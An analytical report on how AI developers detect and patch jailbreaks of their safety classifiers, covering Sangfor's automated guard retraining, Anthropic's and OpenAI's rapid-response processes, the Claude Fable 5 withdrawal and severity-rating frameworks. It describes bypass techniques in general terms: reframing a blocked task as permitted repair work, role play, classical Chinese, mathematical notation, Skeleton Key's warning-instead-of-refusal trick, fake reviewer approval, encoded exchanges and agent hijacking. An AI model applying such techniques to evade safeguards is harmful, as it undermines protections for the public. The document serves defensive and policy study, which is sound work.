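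The next stage checks that each sample is complete and correctly labelled. A general question such as "is this harmful?" tends to either flag or pass both the betting guide and the warning, so the system turns the staff's description into a checklist for that threat. For a jailbreak strategy, it also checks that the batch covers all ten categories of harm. Faulty samples go back for rewriting.

The deployed guard then helps select training data for its successor. It judges every sample eight times, and a sample counts as hard if the guard gets it wrong at least once or has an average confidence of 80% or lower. The system keeps every hard sample and only some of the easy ones, taking a larger proportion of the easy ones from whichever label the guard already handles better.

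The published totals imply that the gambling round had about 1,520 harmful and 560 harmless samples among its 2,080 hard ones. Most were harmful because the old guard model allowed most gambling requests. The system added 380 easy harmful samples (a quarter of 1,520) and 280 easy harmless ones (half of 560), for a total of 2,740. This slightly reduced the share of harmful samples.

Finally, the system trains a new guard from the original base model on all the data it has kept from every round. It scores the guard with F1, which reflects both missed harm and false alarms. The guard can go live if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90, the system generates new data. If it scores between 90 and 95, the system adds a corrective round of training that rewards correct verdicts and penalises missed harm more than false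 alarms. If the guard still falls short on a threat after a second attempt, staff take over.

### What the 16 to 24 hours cover

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the failure and write it up | About 2 hours |
| Language models generate the samples | About 5 hours |
| The system checks and reweights them | About 3 hours |
| Retraining on eight high-end chips | About 6 hours |
| Corrective training, needed in two of the six rounds | About 8 hours |

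A round therefore takes 16 hours, or 24 with the corrective stage. The same work took 40 to 90 hours by hand, so the new process is between 1.7 and 5.6 times as fast. The manual figure is elapsed time, not labour, so it can't be compared with the two hours of staff time.

The steps add up to 16 hours with no time for release review, which Ming and colleagues name as one of the things that now set the pace. They also exclude the time before staff heard of the threat. The 16 to 24 hours are best read as the time to build a patch. The time to fix is longer by an unknown amount, and the delay in detection gives people more time to use the jailbreak.

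Between April and June 2026, Sangfor had 15 new threats to add, and the system closed 14 without a takeover, though staff still confirmed every one. Fifteen cases are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A system that succeeded 80% of the time would close 14 or more about one time in six.

The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that generate the samples write such languages poorly, so the new guard failed twice and the staff took over the case. This limits proliferation in general, since a developer can't generate good training data for an attack that its own models can't reproduce.

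### How far each update carried over

The table gives the F1 scores on test sets that Sangfor drew from its customers' traffic. The middle column shows the guard's score on each threat after it had trained on all the earlier threats but not yet on that one.

| Threat, in order of updating | Original guard | Just before its own round | Just after its own round | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
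| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

On Sangfor's own traffic, training on a threat nearly solved that threat, while training on the others helped much less. Leaving out classical Chinese, which came first, earlier rounds raised a threat's score by an average of about 7 points, and its own round raised it by about 36. Mathematical notation, for example, went from 58 to 69 over five updates, then to 97 after the sixth, which trained on it. This fits the pessimistic view that each patch fixes the problem it targets and only reduces the next one. But three of the threats are topics, such as gambling, and there is little reason to expect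 training on those to help with mathematical notation.

The corrective stage may even weaken the guard against unfamiliar attacks. In the role-play round, it raised the scores on all five threats the guard had trained on by 1 to 5 points, but the score on mathematical notation, which the guard hadn't trained on, fell from 73.2 to 68.7. That is one comparison from one round, so the drop could be due to chance, but a developer who tests only against known attacks would not notice such a loss.

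Ming and colleagues also tested the guard on three published attacks that use the same jailbreak strategies. The test sets for these attacks contain only harmful prompts, so the guard can't raise a false alarm and its F1 score depends only on the share of prompts it catches. If that share is *r*, then F1 = 2*r*/(1 + *r*), so a score of 94.0 on the classical Chinese attack means the guard caught about 89% of the prompts.

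By this conversion, the six updates cut the share of missed prompts from 40% to 11% for classical Chinese, from 30% to 6% for role play and from 44% to 14% for mathematical notation. These three- to fivefold reductions are well short of the 15-fold reduction that Peng and colleagues measured on variants. One likely reason is that somebody else designed these attacks, whereas Peng and colleagues made their variants by altering the attacks in their training data.

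Some general guards did about as well without any patch. The smallest version of Qwen3Guard scored 97.8 on the published role-play attack, against 97.1 for Sangfor's final guard, and the largest scored 91.4 on the mathematical attack, against Sangfor's 92.4. Sangfor's guard had a much clearer advantage on topics such as false territorial claims, where none of the eight general guards scored above 27. Their makers had no reason to train for such claims.

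Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard, which updates itself when a prompt looks unfamiliar. It never flagged the false territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice, because they look like ordinary prompts. On the other four threats, it marked only 20% to 60% of the batch as unfamiliar, compared with 95.5% in its designers' tests. The designers might have tuned it better than a competitor did, but the result is consistent with the earlier concern that its detection rate depends on how closely the test attacks resemble its training data.

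### What the tests leave out

The released test sets consist largely of messages that Sangfor's guard had handled wrongly, either harmful ones it let through or harmless ones it blocked. They must also include messages it handled correctly, because its original scores are far above zero. Selecting for mistakes makes the original guard look worse than it was in everyday use and exaggerates the improvement. The test messages also come from the same traffic as the 30 or more examples that started each round. Ming and colleagues kept the two apart, but they may still be similar because people who use one strategy on one company's products may send similar messages.

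The test set for dangerous safety advice is small. It has 184 messages, so a score of 99.2 means about two errors.

The paper reports no test against an adaptive attacker, one who tries to beat the updated guard while watching what it blocks. The tests described earlier suggest that such an attacker would do far better than these scores imply. The system also handles only a single request or a single exchange, because Sangfor's customers rarely send more, so it doesn't cover attacks that build up over a conversation.

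A frontier developer also has a harder problem. Sangfor's guard blocks requests such as betting advice, for which a miss rate of a few percent may be tolerable. Misses are more dangerous for a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons, and the people trying to get past it may be more skilled and patient. Sangfor's record does support the modest claim that a company with a small security team can add a known threat to a live classifier in about a day of work.

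### Why the training data needs harmless look-alikes

The table's role-play row doesn't show that the update mainly stopped the guard from blocking harmless prompts. Before the update, the guard already caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts, but it also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. Its F1 score was still 84 because most of the prompts in the test set were harmful. After the update, it caught 97.7% of harmful prompts and blocked 1.7% of harmless ones.

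A classifier learns whatever best separates the two labels in its training data. If the harmful samples include many role plays and the harmless ones include almost none, the easiest pattern to learn is that role play is harmful.

So the harmless half of the data has to share the suspicious feature. For a jailbreak strategy, Sangfor applies the same disguise to harmless requests, and 20% to 30% of the harmless samples must also be borderline cases. For a new topic, every harmless sample is a borderline case. One harmful sample is advice to switch on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which can ignite the gas. Its harmless counterpart is advice to open the windows and leave. Both samples have the same subject and tone, so the classifier has to learn the difference in the advice.

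The paper reports no test in which Sangfor removed the look-alikes altogether. The best evidence that they matter is still Qi and colleagues' finding that a guard trained without disguised harmless requests blocked far more borderline ones. Sangfor's ablations, which removed or changed one part of the process at a time, do show that the mix matters.

| Training data for the gambling round | New samples used | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages blocked |
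|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard, no update | None | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| All samples | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% |
| Hard samples only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% |
| Hard samples, with easy ones mainly from the wrong side | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% |
| Sangfor's method | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% |

Training only on the old guard's mistakes made the new guard overcorrect, so it caught fewer harmful messages and blocked far more harmless ones than Sangfor's method did. But training on all 4,000 samples worked about as well as Sangfor's method. The 2.0% and 1.5% results differ by two messages out of 399, and the two approaches scored 98.4 and 98.5 in the role-play round. The reweighting therefore saves training time, and the savings grow when every round retrains on all past data, but these results give little evidence that it makes a better guard.

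The results for hard samples alone probably contain an error. Ming and colleagues report 89.37 as both the catch rate and F1 for role play. Recalculating F1 from the other figures gives about 93.6, so leaving out the easy samples lowered it by about 5 points, not the 9 they report.

Training a guard on new threats could make it worse at general safety screening. Sangfor tracked this on six public benchmarks, and between the original guard and the last one, five scores rose by 0.1 to 3.0 points and one fell by 0.2. Keeping old data and retraining from the base model evidently prevented the forgetting that ruined repeated prefix patches. Sangfor's final guard compares worst with other guards on XSTest, a benchmark designed to expose excessive caution, where it scored 82.7 and the larger versions of Qwen3Guard scored about 90. The paper gives false positive rates for only the gambling and role-play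 sets. It gives none for everyday customer traffic, the rate a customer would most want to know.

### What Anthropic describes and what it has measured

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which is partly redacted, describes the defences meant to stop Claude Opus 4 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the report, staff can often adjust the classifiers in 1 to 10 days, but attacks that expose a basic weakness may need new kinds of defence, which would take weeks to months. The choice of response depends on how widely the jailbreak is known, how much of the model's ability it preserves, what the fix costs and how it would affect legitimate users.

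Anthropic expects to learn of jailbreaks by monitoring past conversations, paying outside firms to watch forums and black markets, and offering bounties of $1,500 to $26,000. It compares the top bounty with the roughly 50 hours a skilled attacker might need, which works out to $520 an hour. Anthropic writes that these measures do not aim to defend against jailbreaks that aren't universal.

All this is a plan, and the 1 to 10 days is Anthropic's estimate of how quickly it can often fix a jailbreak. The report doesn't list when staff learned of each jailbreak or when they fixed it.

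In an offline experiment, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from previous red-teaming into two halves by date. It trained a classifier on proliferated versions of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The update cut the attack success rate from 11% to 0.53%, or from roughly 880 successful prompts to 42 if the halves were equal in size.

Splitting by date makes this a better test of new attacks than most of the laboratory studies, but it is still easier than defending a live product. All the prompts came from the same red-teaming, and people who found a promising approach probably kept using it, so many of the later attacks may be variants of earlier ones. The later attackers were also trying to beat the old classifier and could not adapt to the new one.

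Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deployment could add days. Training and evaluation would take less than three hours of a one-day fix and about 1% of a ten-day fix, so faster training would barely shorten the time Anthropic takes to fix a jailbreak.

After the update, the classifier blocked 21.5% of a set of harmless graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. The increase would mainly affect biology students, who ask such questions far more often than the average user. Anthropic believes that adding harmless advanced biology to the training data, which is Sangfor's remedy, would probably solve this, but it reports no result. Anthropic also warns users that its newer cyber classifiers may change in response to feedback and to what it learns from their use.

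Anthropic tested two later systems on a collection of attacks that had worked on an early prototype. An improved system blocked 93.1% of them and the version prepared for release blocked 98.3%, so about a quarter as many got through. If the release version had been trained on some of these attacks, the gain would mainly reflect memorization.

Anthropic expects its fixes to make the whole system more robust over time, because in its research, training against one category of jailbreak also helped against categories left out of training. Sangfor's results support this only weakly. Training on classical Chinese and role play, along with three topics, improved Sangfor's score for mathematical notation by 11 of a possible 42 points. Anthropic's fixes could still generalize better, because its output classifier looks for a narrow range of dangerous content, which may look much the same whichever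 jailbreak produced it.

### What OpenAI describes and what it has measured

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a loop of reproducing each reported jailbreak, taking measures against it and testing again. It mentions a rapid response team and an automated search for jailbreaks that continues after release.

In the clearest measurement, OpenAI used CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, to test the best universal jailbreak that the automated search had found. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the original safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%. After further work on the safeguards, it solved none.

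That result shows that OpenAI can block the particular attack it was fixing. OpenAI doesn't report how long the fix took or how well it worked against variants. The AI Security Institute, which had found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing, told OpenAI to expect more like them.

The dates in the card put a rough upper limit on how long OpenAI took to respond to findings. Four private red-teaming organisations got access on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI published the card on 9 July, having taken measures against all their findings before launch, so no finding can have waited more than about five weeks. Unlike ordinary attackers, these testers could see the classifier's verdicts live and read the reasoning of the model that reviews suspicious answers. OpenAI therefore had to respond to attacks that most outsiders would have struggled to find, though it could take its time because it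 had not yet released the model.

The repairs also affected ordinary users. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones. It also says it began with strict settings and plans to reduce their effect on legitimate work later. Some of the apparent improvement may come from the strict settings, and part of it may disappear when OpenAI relaxes them.

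OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) promises a 24-hour rapid-response programme for Astra, the model after GPT-5.6, and describes tests to ensure that every jailbreak from earlier testing stays blocked. It gives no repair times. It reports that Astra itself refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this improvement to new ways of training the main model, which take much longer than a classifier update, so it is better evidence of steady investment between releases than of quick patches.

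### Hostile submissions and what defenders can check

These loops all learn from material that attackers wrote. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that a small share of hostile submissions can corrupt the resulting classifier.

A developer can start by having a person confirm each report before the pipeline uses it. Sangfor could have automated this step but kept it manual because the check keeps bad examples out. The check takes little staff time at Sangfor's scale. At two hours per report, a company that got 300 usable reports a month would need about 600 hours of staff time, or around four full-time employees, which a frontier developer could afford.

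Staff also need to check the generated samples, since one accepted report can produce thousands. Sangfor's system checks every label and the balance of every batch, but the same written description guides both the models that produce the samples and the models that check them, so an error in the description would pass through both. A second reviewer working from the raw examples, without the description, would catch more errors.

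Developers should then test the new classifier on a large set of harmless messages not used anywhere in the pipeline, and break down the results by subject, language and format, because an average can hide a serious failure. If a subject makes up one in a thousand of these messages and the classifier starts blocking all of them, the overall false positive rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point.

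Small losses on old jailbreaks can also add up. In each round, Sangfor allows a loss of up to 5 points on any earlier threat, measured against the previous version, so a guard could lose 4 points in each of five consecutive rounds and pass every check. In practice, no threat's score had fallen more than 1.5 points below its level just after the round that addressed it, but measuring against the best score so far would cap the total loss at 5 points.

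Because Sangfor retrains from the base model, it can undo a bad round by discarding the new data and returning to the previous guard. A developer who also records which report each sample came from could remove one submitter's material and train again. Before release, the developer can run the new classifier alongside the old one on live traffic, without acting on its results, and have staff read the messages on which the two disagree. This delays the patch, but it shows staff both the jailbreaks the update was meant to catch and any harmless messages it would start to block.

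## How particular jailbreaks were fixed: Claude Fable 5 and other cases

Sangfor, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly describe how they repair safeguards in general. Accounts of individual jailbreaks add details such as what the finder gained and whether anyone agreed that the jailbreak mattered. The best documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, withdrew on 12 June after the US government intervened over a jailbreak, and brought back on 1 July with a new classifier.

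### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, because the underlying model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on those safeguards in the month before launch. It described them at launch as stricter than ideal and said it aimed to reduce false positives later.

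By 12 June, researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards. According to Techzine's *Fix this code*, the researchers gave the model code with publicly known flaws and asked for a security review, but it refused. They then presented the job as ordinary repair work, and the model did it. After a few more steps, it also wrote test scripts. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

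Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

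The two sides disagree about what happened before that. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly issued the directive after he refused (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's statement mentions no such request. It describes a letter without specific details and only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

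Both accounts could be partly true. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff told officials in talks that the technique was simple, worked on other models and revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. If Anthropic believed this, it might well have seen nothing to fix.

### Whether it was a jailbreak at all

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, a security expert who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, to review Amazon's report. She argued that the model had done what it was meant to do, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. Techzine reports that she thinks no jailbreak occurred, whereas Fortune (2026) reports that she thinks the jailbreak was easy but that Fable's value to defenders outweighs the risk of attackers using it.

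The company with the most to gain from a favourable review had invited Moussouris to read the report. More than a hundred security experts joined her in an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions. But she says she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so the other signatures are better evidence of what security professionals thought of the ban than of what Amazon had found.

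A jailbreak makes a model's safeguards fail, so whether this case counts as one depends on which of the model's two responses was wrong. If the model should have refused the repair job, its safeguards failed when it complied. If it should have agreed to the security review, the refusal was a false positive, and the researchers had only found wording that got them the help a legitimate user should have received from the start.

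Anthropic accepted that Amazon's researchers had bypassed a safeguard, but said the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work that Anthropic blocks out of caution.

### The safety margin and three sizes of jailbreak

In July 2026 Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block. It sorts them into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
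|---|---|---|
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, fixing known flaws | Allow |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block, until Anthropic can verify who is asking |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |

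If Anthropic set the blocking threshold where the high-risk category begins, every high-risk request misjudged as less risky would get through. Anthropic therefore sets the threshold lower, so that a request has to look clearly safe to pass. For Fable 5, it made this safety margin much larger than at any earlier launch.

The margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, which get past the classifier but reach only behaviour within the margin. Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks. It usually rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity, because each gives an attacker access to only one specific dangerous behaviour.

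Anthropic considers the Amazon technique minor. Most of what the researchers got fits that description, since finding flaws that other tools can find is low-risk and fixing known ones is benign. The exploit is harder to call minor, because exploit development is on Anthropic's own high-risk list, which Fable 5 should block. Anthropic replies that every model it tested wrote the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Several less capable models, such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, also found the same flaws as Fable 5.

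This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the technique can't. The researchers used simple, already public flaws that any capable model could find. The same wording, applied to code with a subtle and unknown flaw, might have drawn on abilities that only Fable 5 has. Testing this would require comparing Fable 5, prompted in the same way, with weaker models on hard problems. Anthropic's published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

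A wide margin also makes counts of jailbreaks hard to interpret, because the more harmless requests a classifier blocks, the more jailbreaks people will find that unlock only harmless answers. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the bounty company 0DIN ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks against Fable 5 before the suspension. Eleven worked, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Claude Opus 4.7. The 88% fall from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is probably real progress. But Hall doesn't say what the eleven jailbreaks unlocked, so some may have reached only harmless requests within the margin. Hall also calls eleven a minimum, because the suspension cut the test short. 0DIN sells a scanning product that such results help to promote.

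(Hall blames the suspension on a different jailbreak, which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had published. Anthropic's account and Sacks's reference to a trusted partner of both sides point to Amazon instead.)

### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, then trained a new classifier to block the behaviour the report described. The government let a set of US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, after users had been without it for 19 days.

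That is longer than the 1 to 10 days in which Anthropic had said it could often adjust its classifiers, but the 19 days also include the investigation, the government's tests and the negotiations. The model was switched off during that time, so nobody could use the jailbreak on it. The case is therefore nearly useless as a measure of how fast Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, though it does show how disruptive it can be to switch a model off instead.

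Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The announcement doesn't give the number of cases or describe how much they differed. This matters because a test that repeated one prompt with different code attached would be much easier than one that reworded the prompt each time.

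A persistent user would still get past the classifier occasionally, so the patch's value also depends on whether Anthropic is right that the answers that get through are harmless.

The 99% figure also doesn't cover variants of the reported technique. Amazon's researchers got a blocked task done by presenting it as a permitted one, and there are many other ways to do that. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, variants got past the best patched guard about 16 times as often as the strategies it had trained on. At that ratio, a 1% miss rate on the reported technique would mean a miss rate of about 16% on variants. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio here, but the example shows that variants could succeed far more often than the 99% figure suggests.

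Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, also tested the safeguards. Anthropic's summary of their view calls both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", though Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* applies the phrase to the new ones. Because the assessment also covers the version that Amazon's researchers got past, it doesn't show how much the patch added. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's July test found no universal jailbreak on Fable 5, but nobody had claimed that Amazon's technique was universal.

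The new classifier flags more harmless coding requests because a defender repairing old software and an attacker looking for a way in may send the same code with the same request. The classifier can't distinguish their intentions, so it can't block the attacker without sometimes blocking the defender. Sangfor's remedy of adding harmless look-alikes to the training data works when the harmful and harmless examples differ somewhere in the text, as they do in advice about a gas leak, but these coding requests may be identical.

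When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit, so for the cases in Amazon's report, the patch mostly changes which model might answer. It would be most useful in harder cases, where Fable 5 could find something that Opus 4.8 would miss.

### What standard a released model should meet

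Officials had some reason to act quickly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using capabilities that Anthropic had restricted to trusted partners. Testers had spent thousands of hours on those safeguards, yet a simple rewording got past one of them within days of release. Officials couldn't easily tell from Amazon's report whether this was an isolated gap or the first of many, and a wrong guess could have done serious harm.

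Sacks demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, a test that any model would fail repeatedly. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and the AI Security Institute supports this view with its record of breaking every system it had tested. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt all new releases across the industry. Moussouris added that the ban did more harm to defenders than to attackers, who could turn to Chinese models or to openly downloadable ones that the directive didn't cover. One person told Axios that the directive amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime".

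Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. It objected that this directive followed no such process and used no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak has to be to justify government action.

Officials can reasonably insist that a simple prompt should not be enough to obtain a model's dangerous abilities, and security experts can reasonably reply that this prompt didn't obtain any. Deciding between them requires the test on harder code, whatever the standard for release.

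### Loosening the safeguards afterwards

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic loosened its restrictions on biology questions. The model had launched with almost all of them blocked, because Anthropic's assessments found that it could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower biology classifier. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the list of permitted and forbidden content to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier.

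After the update, the system passed about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. People can now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or symptoms, but the system still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and the design of molecules. Anthropic checked that the narrower classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't report how well the classifier resists jailbreaks. The smaller margin puts allowed requests closer to dangerous ones, so a jailbreak that once reached only harmless material might now reach dangerous material, unless the new classifier is also better at telling the two apart.

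In September the company released a successor, Fable 5.1, whose cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of the reduction comes from a rule change that lets users ask the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them.

In June, Amazon's researchers needed a workaround to get the model to look for flaws. In July a new classifier blocked the workaround, and in September Anthropic made looking for flaws a permitted use. This partly supports Moussouris, who had said all along that defenders need the model to do this. Both changes can count as improvements, although they treated some of the same requests in opposite ways. The July classifier blocked a larger share of attempts at a known jailbreak, and the September rules reduced false positives, partly by permitting some of the same requests.

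Anthropic had required customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days so that staff could study jailbreaks and respond to them. Eligible customers can now use Fable 5.1 with no data kept, until Anthropic finishes a system that stores the data under the customer's control. Staff can't search those customers' past conversations for jailbreaks that the live classifiers missed, so Anthropic may take longer to detect them.

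### How severity scores set the order of repairs

When Anthropic and the government disagreed over Fable 5, they had no shared way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic published a draft severity scale days after the model returned, partly in response to that problem. The scale scores a jailbreak on capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. Capability gain is lower if many of the answers are wrong, because the attacker then needs the expertise that the answers were supposed to replace. Breadth is zero if the technique works on only one vulnerability. Discoverability is highest if the technique is public, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret.

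If assessors had used the scale on Amazon's technique, Anthropic would have given it a zero for capability gain, which ends the scoring at the lowest level. But an official who suspected that the technique would work on harder code might have given it a one. The other three scores would then have counted, and at least two of them would have been high, because the technique took little skill and the press had described it. That one-point difference could have moved the result by several levels. Using the scale would have shown that the two sides needed to agree on capability gain, but it wouldn't have resolved their disagreement.

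The Frontier Model Forum released a similar framework in November 2026 that scores each criterion from zero to three. Tom's Hardware describes what the lowest and highest scores mean.

| Criterion | Score of zero | Score of three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Attacks like those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack |
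| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice gets an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or large infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware compares the framework to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software vulnerabilities. Kumari reports that developers could use the ratings to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

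A jailbreak's severity rating affects how quickly a developer acts. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Under the Forum's framework, developers should still address a jailbreak rated zero, but through their ordinary policies and security practices.

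Both schemes measure capability gain against whatever else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have scored highly if it had got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

This makes sense for setting priorities, but it lets one company's weak safeguards lower the standard for everyone. If one company's model will help with a certain kind of attack, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a rival's model adds little to what attackers can already do and scores low, so the rival has less reason to fix it. Assessors could avoid this by comparing each jailbreak with what attackers could do if every developer met a minimum standard, but they would then be rating harms that attackers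 can already cause.

The discoverability score has a similar weakness. A jailbreak looks less urgent when it is reported privately, although someone else may have found the same technique and not disclosed it.

### Patching a finding or redesigning the defence

Anthropic's *Strengthening Our Safeguards Through Collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) describes how testers from both governments attacked its classifiers. One technique used false signals in the text, such as a claim that a human reviewer had already approved the content, and Anthropic patched it. Another was a universal jailbreak that encoded the harmful exchange so that the usual detection missed it. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness behind this jailbreak, rather than blocking only the one exploit.

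New training examples were enough to fix the false approval because the classifier had learned to accept it and could learn not to. Encoded exchanges instead exploited how the system processed text. If a classifier can't detect the harmful content in the text it is given, more examples of harmful content help little, and each new encoding needs its own patch. A developer can often recognise this problem because successive patches keep failing in the same way. The classifiers Anthropic described in 2026 address a weakness of this sort by judging an answer together with the conversation that led to it, though Anthropic's 2025 account doesn't specify what it rebuilt.

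Redesign takes longer than patching, weeks to months by Anthropic's estimate, and in the meantime the developer has to leave the jailbreak unfixed or patch each new form of it. Redesign can also open new gaps, since the new system has had less testing than the old one. It makes sense for a universal jailbreak on a dangerous subject, but it would have been hard to justify for a minor one like Amazon's.

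OpenAI described its own tests with the two governments that same month in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to Build More Secure AI Systems*. CAISI had found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the model could have taken control of the computer session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

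This is among the shortest repair times any developer has published, but it is a poor guide to how quickly developers can fix jailbreaks. The vulnerabilities were faults in ordinary software, which engineers can find and remove. The hijacking technique exploited the model's tendency to follow instructions, which engineers can't remove by deleting a line of code. A developer could break this attack chain in a day by repairing the software and still have a model that attackers could hijack.

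### One technique on many companies' models

A company's fix usually covers only its own products, but a jailbreak may also work on other companies' models. Microsoft found this with Skeleton Key, an attack that gets a model to add a warning to its answer instead of refusing. *Mitigating Skeleton Key*, by Microsoft's Mark Russinovich, described the attack in June 2024. In tests that April and May, it had worked on models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere, though it worked on OpenAI's GPT-4 only when the attacker put the request in the system instructions.

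Microsoft told the other developers about Skeleton Key before publishing it and added filters to the models it hosts for customers. Those filters could not protect people who used the same models elsewhere. Five months later, in Peng and colleagues' experiment, a version of Skeleton Key still worked on GPT-4o behind Meta's guard model. They may have tested a version of GPT-4o from before the warning, and they don't show that Microsoft's filters failed. But their result illustrates that a published technique can still work months later against a system that nobody has patched for it.

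Disclosure of the Skeleton Key jailbreak worked as intended because Microsoft had the contacts to tell its competitors. By contrast, xAI sent only an automated reply when Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak in October 2025. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon.

That jailbreak was far worse on nearly any severity scale than the one that took Fable 5 offline, because it worked across many requests and concerned a weapon that could kill large numbers of people. If urgency followed severity, xAI would have acted faster than Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the companies' urgency better than risk does. They point out that Anthropic opened its reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks, which lets researchers publish their findings and tell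 other affected companies, only after the government had acted on Fable 5. Its programme for chemical and biological jailbreaks, where the potential harm is greater, still bars participants from disclosing their findings.

### How cases become public

The cases above became public for unusual reasons. The government shut down a product, companies chose to describe tests that had ended well, Microsoft's own staff made the discovery, and a researcher lost patience with a company that didn't answer. Jailbreaks that a developer quietly fixed within hours rarely become public, and neither do those that attackers still use in secret. Bounty participants can't publish the jailbreaks they find, because their terms require secrecy.

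A single case can still refute a general claim. Fable 5 shows that thousands of hours of testing before release can miss a simple bypass, and xAI's silence shows that developers don't always respond to serious reports. But published cases can't be used to estimate a typical repair time, however many there are, because nobody knows how many jailbreaks they were selected from. If a company fixed 50 jailbreaks in a year and described only the four that went best, all four accounts could be accurate even if the other 46 fixes took months.

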